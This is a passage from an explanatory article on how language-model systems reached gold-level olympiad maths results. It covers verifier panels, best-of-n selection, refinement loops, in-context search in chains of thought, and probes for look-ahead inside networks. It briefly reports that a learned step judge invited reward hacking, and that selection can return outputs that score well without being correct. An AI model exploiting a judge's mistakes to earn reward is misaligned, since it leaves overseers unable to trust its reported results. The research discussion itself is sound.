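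The mixed panel works because the two specialists miss different errors. SFT alone accepted eight wrong proofs, and RL rejected six of them. Mahdavi and colleagues found that combining different judges rarely beat the best single one, but they averaged the judges' scores to pick the best of several proofs. Nvidia instead rejects a proof if any judgment is negative, so one judge can block a proof by catching an error the other misses, even if an average would hide that error.

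The panel accepted two wrong proofs. One had only a minor formal fault, and the jury gave it 6 points. The other received no points because it relied on a false claim of symmetry and reached an answer that a simple counterexample disproves. The three checkpoints still gave it a perfect score in all 24 of their judgments. The panel accepted this proof in round 6, so the number of accepted problems rose in that round but the points didn't.

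These error rates may be too low, because the jury that decided which proofs were correct also consisted of language models. Like Nvidia's own panel, it had overrated the contest proofs of problems 3 and 6. If the panel and the jury miss some of the same errors, the table counts the resulting false accepts as correct.

### What follows for OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The open systems show that publicly available models could reach a gold-level score on the 2025 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were both public before the contest, and a loop of about six steps was enough to take each from no medal to five solved problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have reached their scores in a similar way.

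They could also have done it with a better model and much less machinery. In Cline's blind-graded test of the 2026 problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash earned 30 points, the same as Nvidia's system, for about 12 cents, which is far too little to pay for 2.31 billion tokens. The grading was unofficial and the score comes from a single run, but the result suggests that a system's score alone is a poor guide to how much computation it used. The model needn't be large either. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gold-level result on the 2025 problems with an open model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time.

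OpenAI's team didn't say in the Sequoia Capital interview how much parallel compute it used. The contest's time limit doesn't narrow the amount down much, because Nvidia's system wrote hundreds of proofs for each problem and judged them thousands of times within a session, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have at least as much hardware.

Two details suggest that the undisclosed systems differed from the open ones. First, Google DeepMind said that Gemini combines several solutions before it answers, while Nvidia gained nothing overall from merging proofs. Google DeepMind may have trained its model to combine solutions, whereas Nvidia only prompted for it, or combining may have contributed little to Gemini's result. Second, on problem 6 of 2025, Huang and Yang's loop ended with Gemini still giving a wrong answer, while OpenAI's model wrote "No answer". So OpenAI's system was better at recognising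 failure, which could have come from the model's training, a stricter verifier or the rule for choosing what to submit.

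## Does sampling many proofs and choosing one count as search?

A system that writes 32 proofs and submits the best one is searching, but only in a weak sense. It generates and evaluates candidates, but its evaluation of one proof doesn't affect how it writes another. The refinement pools that DeepSeek and Nvidia built use evaluations to guide later proofs, which makes them much more like AlphaProof. So "no search" can be true of one gold-level system and false of another, even if both write only prose.

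### The parts of a search

Researchers disagree about what counts as search even when they know exactly how a procedure works. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay about detecting search inside neural networks, gives natural selection as a disputed example and Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, as one that most people accept. Both generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to refine what comes next. That suggests four parts to look for:

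- a space of candidates, such as all the proofs a model might write;
- a generator, which produces candidates from that space;
- an evaluation of the candidates;
- a rule that uses the evaluation to decide which candidates to keep or what to try next.

The table covers only what happens outside the model, where the scaffold or search program does its work.

| Procedure | Candidates | Generator | Evaluation | What the evaluation decides |
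|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | One whole proof | The model, run once | None | Nothing |
| Majority vote | Final answers | The model, run many times | How many attempts agree | Which answer to keep |
| Best-of-n with self-selection | Whole proofs | The model, run n times | The model's own scores or comparisons | Which proof to keep |
| Refinement pool | Whole proofs, including flawed ones | The model, given an earlier proof and critiques of it | Scores and written critiques | Which proofs to keep, what to rewrite and when to stop |
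| Tree search over proof steps | Partial proofs | A network that suggests the next step | A check of each step and an estimate of how much remains | Which partial proof to extend and when to stop |

Majority voting works for problems with a final answer, but it is of little use for proofs because it counts matching outputs, and two correct proofs of the same statement rarely have the same wording. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of ways to use test-time compute, defines best-of-n as drawing n outputs, scoring each with a scoring function and returning the one with the highest score. In self-selection, the model scores its own outputs. The definition doesn't require the scores to be accurate, and the survey warns that best-of-n can return an output that scores highly without being good.

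Huang and Yang's loop, which rewrites a single solution until it passes, is a refinement pool with room for one proof.

### What more attempts can and can't do

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that they include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, for example, 32 attempts include a correct proof 48% of the time, and 128 attempts 92% of the time.

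This is too optimistic when p is an average over problems of different difficulty. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 15 problems from the AIME, the American exam with whole-number answers. With one attempt at each, the model solved one. If p were 1/15 for every problem, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly produce at least one correct answer to every problem. But four problems had no correct answer in 200 attempts. For those four, p was probably close to zero, so more sampling would help very little.

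The system also has to find the correct attempt. A majority vote picked the right answer to four of the 15 problems. When Gemini checked every solution 50 times, compared the closest contenders and submitted the winner, it got eight right, out of the 11 problems where at least one solution had the correct answer. On one problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, so the vote chose it, but a single solution gave the correct answer, 601. The checks gave that solution an average score of 98%, while no wrong answer got more than 76%. The example shows how checking can find a rare correct solution that a vote would miss, though these figures come from one run on a small exam.

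A verifier also accepts some wrong proofs. Let t be the rate at which it accepts correct proofs and f the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Of all the attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs of a hard problem, each with probability p = 0.02 of being correct, so about 20 are correct and 980 are wrong. The error rates in this example are close to those of Nvidia's looser 14-of-16 rule and of the panel Nvidia used in the contest.

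| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| f | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Correct proofs accepted | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | about 167 | about 10 |
| Chance that an accepted proof is correct | about 5% | about 29% |

The strict verifier rejects half of the correct proofs that the lenient one would accept. A proof it accepts is about six times as likely to be correct as one the lenient verifier accepts, but is still more likely to be wrong than right.

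The number of attempts doesn't appear in the second formula. Writing 10,000 proofs instead of 1,000 would yield ten times as many accepted proofs, both correct and incorrect, so the share that are correct would stay the same. That share rises if the verifier gets better or if p rises. If the model rewrote its proofs until 30% of them were correct, about 90% of the proofs accepted by the same strict verifier would be correct. Refinement helps so much in large part because it raises p.

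The formula is a simplification because it treats t as fixed. Zhao and colleagues found that selection became more accurate as the number of samples grew, even when they counted only problems where at least one sample was correct. They think a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly argued, which a verifier can recognise more easily.

When a problem is so hard that p is zero, every accepted proof is wrong, whatever the value of t. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of the last two problems of the 2025 USAMO. All 48 were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't fix this, presumably because GPT-5 tended to miss the same errors each time.

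Rejecting a proof when any one check finds a fault works better than voting. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a version in which the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct ones and, as their figures imply, about 34% of the wrong ones. The repeated checks accepted 85% and 18%, respectively. If 2% of sampled proofs are correct (p = 0.02), repeated checking would raise the chance that an accepted proof is correct only from about 5% to about 9%, so a system facing a hard problem needs a much stricter verifier or better proofs to check.

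### Why some researchers call it search

Zhao and colleagues call their method "sampling-based search" and describe it as a form of generate-and-test. They use "search" for the computation that finds candidates and "verification" for the computation that checks them. In that usage, MathArena's best-of-32 evaluation was also a search.

A definition from AI safety supports the same conclusion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't make a system an optimizer under this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

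Best-of-n fits this definition if the "system" is the model and scaffold together. That system searches a set of proofs for the one with the highest score, and the grading instructions contain explicit criteria for scoring. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once a system selects among many options by some criterion, that criterion "has become an objective of sorts", because so much of the output depends on it. For a best-of-n system, the criterion is the judge's approval, which usually goes with correctness but isn't the same thing.

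The argument doesn't extend to the model by itself. A network that writes good proofs might search as it writes, or training might have given it habits that produce good proofs without search. Best-of-n adds a small optimizer around the network but doesn't show which of these happens inside it.

### What independent sampling lacks

One objection to counting this as search is that the attempts don't inform one another. If the first of 32 attempts shows that induction on n can't work, the other 31 may still try it, because the scaffold passes nothing between them. Zhao and colleagues' method does compare solutions side by side, which helps the model locate errors, but the comparison happens after the model has finished writing them.

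A selection method can be elaborate and still only choose among finished proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had one of OpenAI's open models write 256 proofs of a USAMO problem, cut them to 16 in a knockout tournament, and judged each survivor 32 times. This picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler method never did. The early rounds determined which proofs got more scrutiny, but no result was used to write a new proof.

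A best-of-n scaffold also never judges a partial proof, so it can't abandon a bad start early as a tree search can. This can be very wasteful. If a proof has ten steps and a model gets each step right half of the time, only one complete attempt in 1,024 will be right throughout, on average. If a program could reliably judge each step as soon as the model wrote it, the model would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. These numbers are invented, and the comparison overstates the benefit of checking each step, because a valid step can still lead nowhere. AlphaProof needed an estimate of how much of the proof remained as well as Lean's check of each step.

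The amount of selection is small too. *Searching for Search* suggests measuring it in bits, where picking one solution from 2^N candidates counts as N bits. Choosing the best of 32 proofs contributes five bits, and choosing the best of Nvidia's 384 first-round attempts contributes fewer than nine. Yet if a model had two plausible continuations at each of 1,000 tokens, it could write 2^1000 different texts. Almost all the narrowing from possible texts to a valid proof happens while the model writes. So if search explains a gold-level score, it can't mainly be search among finished proofs.

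These objections are much weaker against a refinement pool. When DeepSeek's scaffold gives the model a proof along with critiques of it, the evaluation of one candidate shapes the next. One surviving proof can lead to several rewrites, so the drafts form a tree. Each node is a complete draft rather than a sequence of checked steps, but a draft with one broken lemma is much like a partial proof.

The quality of the evaluation matters more here, because it affects what the model writes as well as what the system submits. A wrong evaluation can lead the search away from a solution. Huang and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 IMO problems and marked the proofs themselves. A direct attempt earned 13 of 42 points. Refinement guided by 12 checks of the whole proof earned 17, and refinement guided by checks of progressively smaller parts earned 22, with about a quarter fewer tokens. On problem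 5, however, both kinds of refinement earned 4 points, while the direct attempt earned 6. A single run on six problems can't rule out chance, but the researchers also saw correct solutions get worse during refinement on another set of problems.

### Selection and control

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of process. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that discussions of optimization should separate them. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final choice counts. A control process can follow only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can correct its course, but it can't make several flights and keep the best one.

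Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. Its power is limited because it makes only one pass. Natural selection is far more powerful because each round starts from what survived the last. Best-of-n is a filter, while a refinement pool selects repeatedly.

A single chain of thought looks like control from the outside, since the scaffold receives only one proof, including any wrong turns it contains. Search and control can also be nested. Demski points out that a chess program can't take back a move, so playing the game is a control problem, but the program chooses each move by searching. Similarly, an olympiad contestant submits one solution per problem but can throw away any number of drafts first.

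Demski also observes that selection turns into control as evaluation takes more resources, because a system that can't check many options has to make the first one good. Lean lets AlphaProof check a huge number of steps with little compute per step. A system that writes proofs in prose needs a long and fallible judgment of each one, so it gains more from a model that writes good proofs on the first attempt. This may be why better training could replace so much of the search machinery.

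The boundary isn't sharp, and Demski doesn't claim that it is. The later essay *searching for searching for search* notes that even a thermostat could count as searching over the options "up" and "down". Its broadest definition of search covers so many processes that the essay dismisses it as useless for finding search in a network. That is a good reason to ask which parts of a search process a system has, rather than only whether it searches.

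### Which systems worked without explicit search?

A system that writes one chain of thought and submits the result does no explicit search outside the model, though the chain itself might still contain a search.

Majority voting and best-of-n do without search only if "search" means guided search. They explicitly choose among finished samples, but they never use an evaluation to decide what to write next.

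Huang and Yang's loop and the DeepSeek and Nvidia systems search explicitly over whole proofs. Their scaffolds use evaluations to decide what to rewrite and when to stop, and the goal test is whether the verifier accepts the proof. Their verifiers are not formal, and they don't run a tree search over individual proof steps.

It is harder to say whether the July 2025 systems count as search, though neither relied on a single chain of reasoning. OpenAI's "multi-agent component" could have been anything from a filter to a refinement pool. Zhao and colleagues mention another possibility, in which a central model assigns the attempts so that they cover the options more systematically.

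Google DeepMind said that Gemini combines its solutions, which isn't quite the same as selecting one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* distinguishes methods that rank a list of outputs from methods that turn the list into something new. A model that merges several drafts may never score any of them, and then it has candidates and a generator but no separate evaluation. Or it may judge the drafts as it reads them and keep only the sound parts. In that case it has all four parts of a search, with the judging and selecting hidden in its chain of thought.

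## Does a long chain of thought carry out a search?

A model that writes a single chain of thought has no outside program to compare candidates for it, but it could compare them itself as it writes. The hypothesis of internalized search, or in-context search, is that training teaches a model to propose a step, test it, and return to an earlier point if it fails (backtracking), all within one stretch of text. The evidence supports a modest version of this. Reasoning models do try alternatives and backtrack, and training makes them do it more. But they explore unsystematically, and almost all the detailed studies use puzzles rather than proofs.

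### A search written out as text

In the 24 game, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each of them once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Suppose the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13. A chain of thought might run like this invented example:

> 13 − 9 = 4, so I have 4, 4 and 10 left. 4 × 4 = 16, and 16 + 10 = 26. Too big. 16 − 10 = 6. No. 4 × 10 = 40, and 40 − 4 = 36. No. Let me start differently. 9 + 13 = 22, which is only 2 short, but 4 and 10 can't make 2. Wait, after 13 − 9 = 4 I never tried 10 − 4 = 6. That leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. So (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

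The text runs in a straight line, but the attempts in it form a tree:

```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 13 − 9 = 4    leaves 4, 4, 10
│   ├── 4 × 4 = 16    leaves 10, 16    26 or 6, dead end
│   ├── 4 × 10 = 40   leaves 4, 40     36, dead end
│   └── 10 − 4 = 6    leaves 4, 6      4 × 6 = 24, solved
└── 9 + 13 = 22   leaves 4, 10, 22    can't make the missing 2, dead end
```

The chain of thought leaves the upper branch too early, tries the lower one, then returns to the upper one. It has all four parts of a search: partial solutions as candidates, a model that proposes them, arithmetic that evaluates them, and results that affect what the model tries next. The goal test is whether the number is 24.

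An outside program can search the same tree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses these four numbers to illustrate Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a program prompts the model for three possible steps at each level. The model rates each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program drops the bad ones and expands the most promising. The program stores the tree and selects which position to expand next. In a chain of thought, the text is the only record of what the model has tried, and the model itself has to identify 10 − 4 as a remaining option.

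A correct answer doesn't show whether a model searched for it. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked several reasoning models to make 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta went straight to (3 − 11/11) × 12. DeepSeek-R1 found the same solution after trying other combinations, such as 11 + 11 + 12/3, which makes 26.

### Training on written-out searches

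A language model can learn to search in text if it sees examples. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target varies. They wrote simple search programs using 12 strategies, ran them on 500,000 problems, and turned each search into a string of text, including all its dead ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of the format, with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. The search begins with 2 × 5 = 10, but adding or subtracting the unused 3 gives 13 or 7. After another failure, it goes back to the start and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

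One model was trained on searches, only 57% of which reached their target. A comparison model of the same size was trained on a correct solution to every problem, with no mistakes. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51% and the comparison model 26%, so training on failed attempts helped more than training on extra correct solutions. The model trained on searches did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, but it had to do its own arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

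The researchers then trained the model further on its own successful attempts. After that, it solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The model had therefore learned to do something more flexible than copy one program.

In *Stream of Search*, the researchers supplied the searches. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar method for reasoning in general in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*. An ordinary chain of thought, like a textbook solution, leaves out much of the work of finding it. They suggested teaching models to produce that work by training them on written-out searches and then applying reinforcement learning. They also reported that leading models already behaved in ways "consistent with in-context search". This is fairly weak evidence that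 the models were searching, since a model could pick up phrases like "let me try something else" from human writing without using them to guide a search.

### Search-like habits without examples

Better evidence comes from models that nobody had shown how to search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it checked its work and explored alternatives more often.

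At one point in training, DeepSeek's model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often in its chains of thought. In DeepSeek's example, the model stops partway through solving an equation, announces an "aha moment" and returns to the original equation. It then starts with the same step as before, squaring both sides. A model can go back without trying anything new, so counting words like "wait" can overstate how much it explores.

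DeepSeek had also tried to build search into training and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, summarises the reasons. The team dropped rewards for individual steps because it was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. A learned judge of steps also invited reward hacking, where a model earns rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

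The other abandoned method was Monte Carlo tree search, which needs a second model to estimate how promising each unfinished solution is. DeepSeek found this model hard to train, and without it the system couldn't keep improving through search. AlphaProof used Lean to help with the equivalent task.

R1-Zero's success shows that a model can develop search-like habits without a search program in training or at test time. DeepSeek's failed attempts to use search programs are much weaker evidence that such programs are useless, since they come from one team early in one project. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put Monte Carlo tree search back into reinforcement learning. Its program scores intermediate steps and picks which unfinished branch to extend from anywhere in the tree. DeepSeek later used a learned judge to train DeepSeekMath-V2, though the judge scored whole proofs rather than steps.

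### Which habits matter

Reinforcement learning doesn't bring out these habits in every model. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after the same training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers trained Llama on a few worked examples that included backtracking and then repeated the reinforcement learning, after which Llama did as well as Qwen.

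In one further test, the examples contained only empty or meaningless filler in place of reasoning, and Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer text alone wasn't enough. In another, the examples showed the right habits but reached wrong answers, and Llama improved just as much as with correct examples, so the habits evidently mattered more than whether the solutions were correct.

This is the best evidence that search-like behaviour contributes to success, because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the effect. But they used small models and a game in which checking an answer takes one line of arithmetic. Kanishk Gandhi also worked on *Stream of Search* and has worked with Xiang, so the three papers aren't fully independent evidence for the hypothesis.

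### Trees reconstructed from chains of thought

Since 2025, several groups have reconstructed trees from the chains of thought that reasoning models produce in ordinary use. Typically, a language model splits a chain into steps and identifies which earlier step each one builds on. *Playing Psychic* (2026) does this for programming problems and uses the shape of the tree to predict whether the answer is right.

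Zeng and colleagues used their trees to compare reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. On the 24 game, DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than DeepSeek-V3, although each of its attempts was about as likely to succeed as one of V3's. It solved more because it made more attempts, and more varied ones, within a single chain. This part of the benefit resembles drawing more samples and keeping one that works, except that the earlier attempts stay in the model's context.

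By contrast, on MATH-500, a standard set of competition mathematics problems, the models tried far fewer solutions, and the share of attempts that succeeded was by far the best predictor of a correct final answer. When Zeng and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning, the one trained on the 24 game began to jump between more distant parts of the tree, while the one trained on mathematics jumped less and got more of its attempts right. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce a model's need to search when most attempts follow one or two standard routes.

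*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) also found that the shape of the reasoning tree depends on the task. One model's trees for mathematics problems grew deep through repeated backtracking, while its trees for programming problems were broad, with many undeveloped parallel ideas. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted words that signal a change of approach and found that correct chains usually backtracked less often but spent longer on each new path. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 was an exception on mathematics.

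*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction. It studied Qwen3-8B on the 24 game, logic-grid puzzles and planning problems. A program checked whether a correct solution was still reachable from each position in a chain, which showed whether the model was right to abandon an approach or did so too early. About half of the steps that contained words for switching approach left a branch that could no longer lead to a correct solution.

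The model also abandoned many branches that could still have worked, as the invented chain does after 4 × 10. Depending on the task, it returned to between a fifth and seven tenths of them. It typically spent about 21% of the whole chain working elsewhere. When it had wrongly declared a branch impossible, it returned less often and typically spent 37.5% of the chain elsewhere. Neither mistake made a wrong answer much more likely, because the model usually found another route.

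The model was worse at recognising when it had succeeded. Between a sixth and a third of the failed chains contained a correct solution that the model then abandoned. When it rechecked a result, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time.

The figures for abandoned branches need some caution, because human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps that the method flagged as premature abandonment. The reviewers often couldn't tell from the text whether a branch could still lead to a solution. Li and colleagues also exclude mathematical proof from their method, since nobody can compute whether an unfinished prose proof can still succeed.

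A tree reconstructed from a chain of thought is also an analyst's description of it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of backtracking in text, represents chains as trees but calls this "purely a notational device". The model continues from the text so far and has no tree to consult.

### How unsystematic the search is

A systematic search eventually covers every possibility, so unlike a lucky one, it is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* that reasoning models wander instead of searching systematically. They set three conditions for a systematic search: every step must be legal, the search must reach a solution, and every step must either lead to a solution or rule something out.

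Many chains don't meet these conditions. Given 2, 8, 12 and 13 in the 24 game, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 as if it hadn't already tried it. Another model alternated between the same two ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

A simple formula shows why wandering can go unnoticed. Suppose a problem takes d two-way choices in a row and has m correct endings. At each choice, the solver considers both options with probability q and otherwise overlooks one of them. Lu and colleagues give its chance of finding a solution as

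1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9 and ten correct endings, the solver almost always succeeds when d is 5, but its chance of success falls to 77% when d is 20 and to 6% when d is 50. The formula treats the endings as independent, although overlooking an early branch would miss every solution on that branch. Still, it explains how a model can do very well on short problems and then fail abruptly on longer ones.

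Lu and colleagues asked six models, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items. All six missed more of the orderings as the number of possibilities grew. Most proofs don't require such complete coverage, because one valid argument is enough. Coverage matters more in a proof by cases, where overlooking a case leaves a gap.

### When separate attempts work better

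Even when a model can backtrack, starting afresh may use computation better. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained some small models on written-out searches and others only on correct solutions, then gave both kinds the same amount of test-time compute. The models trained on searches used it to write one long chain, and the others used it for many separate attempts.

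Separate attempts worked better than backtracking on Countdown. The backtracking model had reproduced the inefficient search in its training data, and larger versions did no better. Long chains also take a lot of computation, because the computation for each new token grows with the amount of text before it. The backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku has a much deeper search tree, with about 60 squares to fill, so starting over loses a lot of useful progress.

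The comparison partly favours separate attempts because a program could instantly check whether any of them was correct, and a system choosing among prose proofs has no such check. An olympiad proof that depends on a long series of lemmas may also be more like Sudoku than Countdown, but nobody has run this experiment on proofs.

Reinforcement learning changed the result on Countdown. The backtracking model went on to solve nearly 70% of the problems, compared with 57% for the search it had originally copied. Its pattern of mistakes also no longer matched that search. The other model solved more problems on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped much less.

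### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A month before the 2025 olympiad, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a widely discussed paper that tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The models' accuracy collapsed once the puzzles passed a certain size. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple team took this as a sign that the models' reasoning fails when they have to plan far ahead.

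*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the length of a puzzle's solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, but a simple rule determines each one. When asked to write a short program that prints the moves, rather than list them all, several of the same kinds of model answered with very high accuracy. Critics also pointed out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

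The Apple researchers replied that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They had also given the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, but it didn't help, and they found the same with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle.

Both sides are partly right, but much of their dispute isn't about search. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves or go back. Failing at 32,767 moves therefore shows that a model can't reliably carry out a very long procedure in text. The critics' test doesn't show an ability to search either, because a model can recall the program from standard textbook exercises. The failures on River Crossing with three pairs are more relevant, because a solver has to reject illegal moves and sometimes bring people back across the river. These failures fit the finding that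 models in early 2025 explored unreliably.

### New abilities or sharper ones?

If reasoning models search in their chains of thought, they may have learned to do so during reinforcement learning, or the base model may already have had the ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

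The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest 2024 AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge.

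One study concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce, and can narrow the range of problems it solves. Training on a stronger model's output did extend that range. The study also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the original model. They were similar to what the original would be likely to write, though this test covered only two problems.

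The result fits Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen and Llama, since reinforcement learning can strengthen only habits that sometimes appear in successful attempts. It is also compatible with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reasoning models explore more. Zeng and colleagues measured variety within one chain, while Yue and colleagues measured it across many, and a model can try more ideas in each chain but still write chains that resemble one another.

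*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the finding holds for standard training but doesn't treat it as a permanent limit. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach. The paper proposes a curriculum to get around this. It counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves problems that the original couldn't solve with the same large number of attempts.

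By that standard, Qin and colleagues' Countdown result is suggestive but not conclusive. After reinforcement learning, their backtracking model solved more problems than the search program it had copied, but they tested it on one long chain per problem, before and after that training, rather than on hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change their own result. The companies' olympiad models probably had far more of this training than the models in Yue and colleagues' study.

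In a contest, improving an existing ability can matter as much as adding a new one, because a proof approved by a fallible verifier is more likely to be correct when more of the proofs it checks are correct.

### What "internalized search" can mean

The evidence supports using "internalized search" to describe how a trained model writes. Within one chain of thought, the model tries partial solutions and judges them, and the results influence what it tries next. This helps it solve problems, but it doesn't reproduce AlphaProof's tree search. The model keeps no reliable record of what it has tried, isn't guaranteed to cover the alternatives, and sometimes abandons a correct answer.

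OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their finished proofs from the 2025 olympiad without the chains of thought behind them, so it is unknown how much of the result came from search within the chain of thought. A proof also lacks a simple test of success like the one in the 24 game, where the arithmetic must equal 24, so the model has to judge whether it has finished.

Some of the search may also happen inside the network, where studies of the text alone can't find it. Late in its training on Countdown, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "too high" and went from one attempt to the next until it found the answer. Qin and colleagues suspected that their backtracking model could look at least one step ahead without writing that step down. They trained another version on searches with one step left out, and it did better than the version that wrote out every step.

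## Is there evidence of planning inside the network?

Researchers have found planning inside some neural networks, most clearly in those that play chess or solve puzzles. Language models also look ahead before they write, but the known examples mostly span a few words or a line of verse. In mathematics, the evidence suggests that the network looks only a short way ahead and that longer reasoning has to be written out. No study of the internals of the gold-level olympiad models appears to have been published, so this evidence applies to them only indirectly.

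A language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run of calculations through the network's layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. When a model writes out a search in a chain of thought, the search takes many forward passes and readers can see its dead ends. If the model looked ahead inside the network, the text would not show it. The hidden state would already contain information about a later word or step, and that information would influence what the model writes now.

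### Reading a plan and changing it

One way to look for a hidden plan is to train a small program, called a probe, on hidden states recorded from many examples. The probe learns to predict something from those states, such as the word that will end the current line. If it predicts well on new examples, the hidden states contain that information.

A probe may be able to predict a future output from the hidden state even if the network doesn't use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could probably predict many future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although such counting takes no planning. So researchers also change the hidden state and check whether the output changes to match. If they replace "rabbit" with "green" in the hidden state and the line of verse then ends in "green", the hidden state helped determine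 the ending.

Hanna and Ameisen also require what they call backward planning, meaning that the planned word must shape the words leading up to it. A model planning to use "rabbit", for example, should write a line in which a rabbit makes sense. This is closer to what people normally mean by a plan, since it involves choosing steps to reach a goal.

### Chess and Sokoban

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which suggests a move in a single forward pass. They focused on positions that are hard to judge without considering later moves.

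Researchers found three signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Altering the hidden states for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some of the network's components carried information from the squares of future moves back to the squares of earlier ones. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, though only in positions where the network had found a single best line.

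*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to as many as seven moves ahead and found signs that the network processes several alternative lines. The depth of this look-ahead depended heavily on the position.

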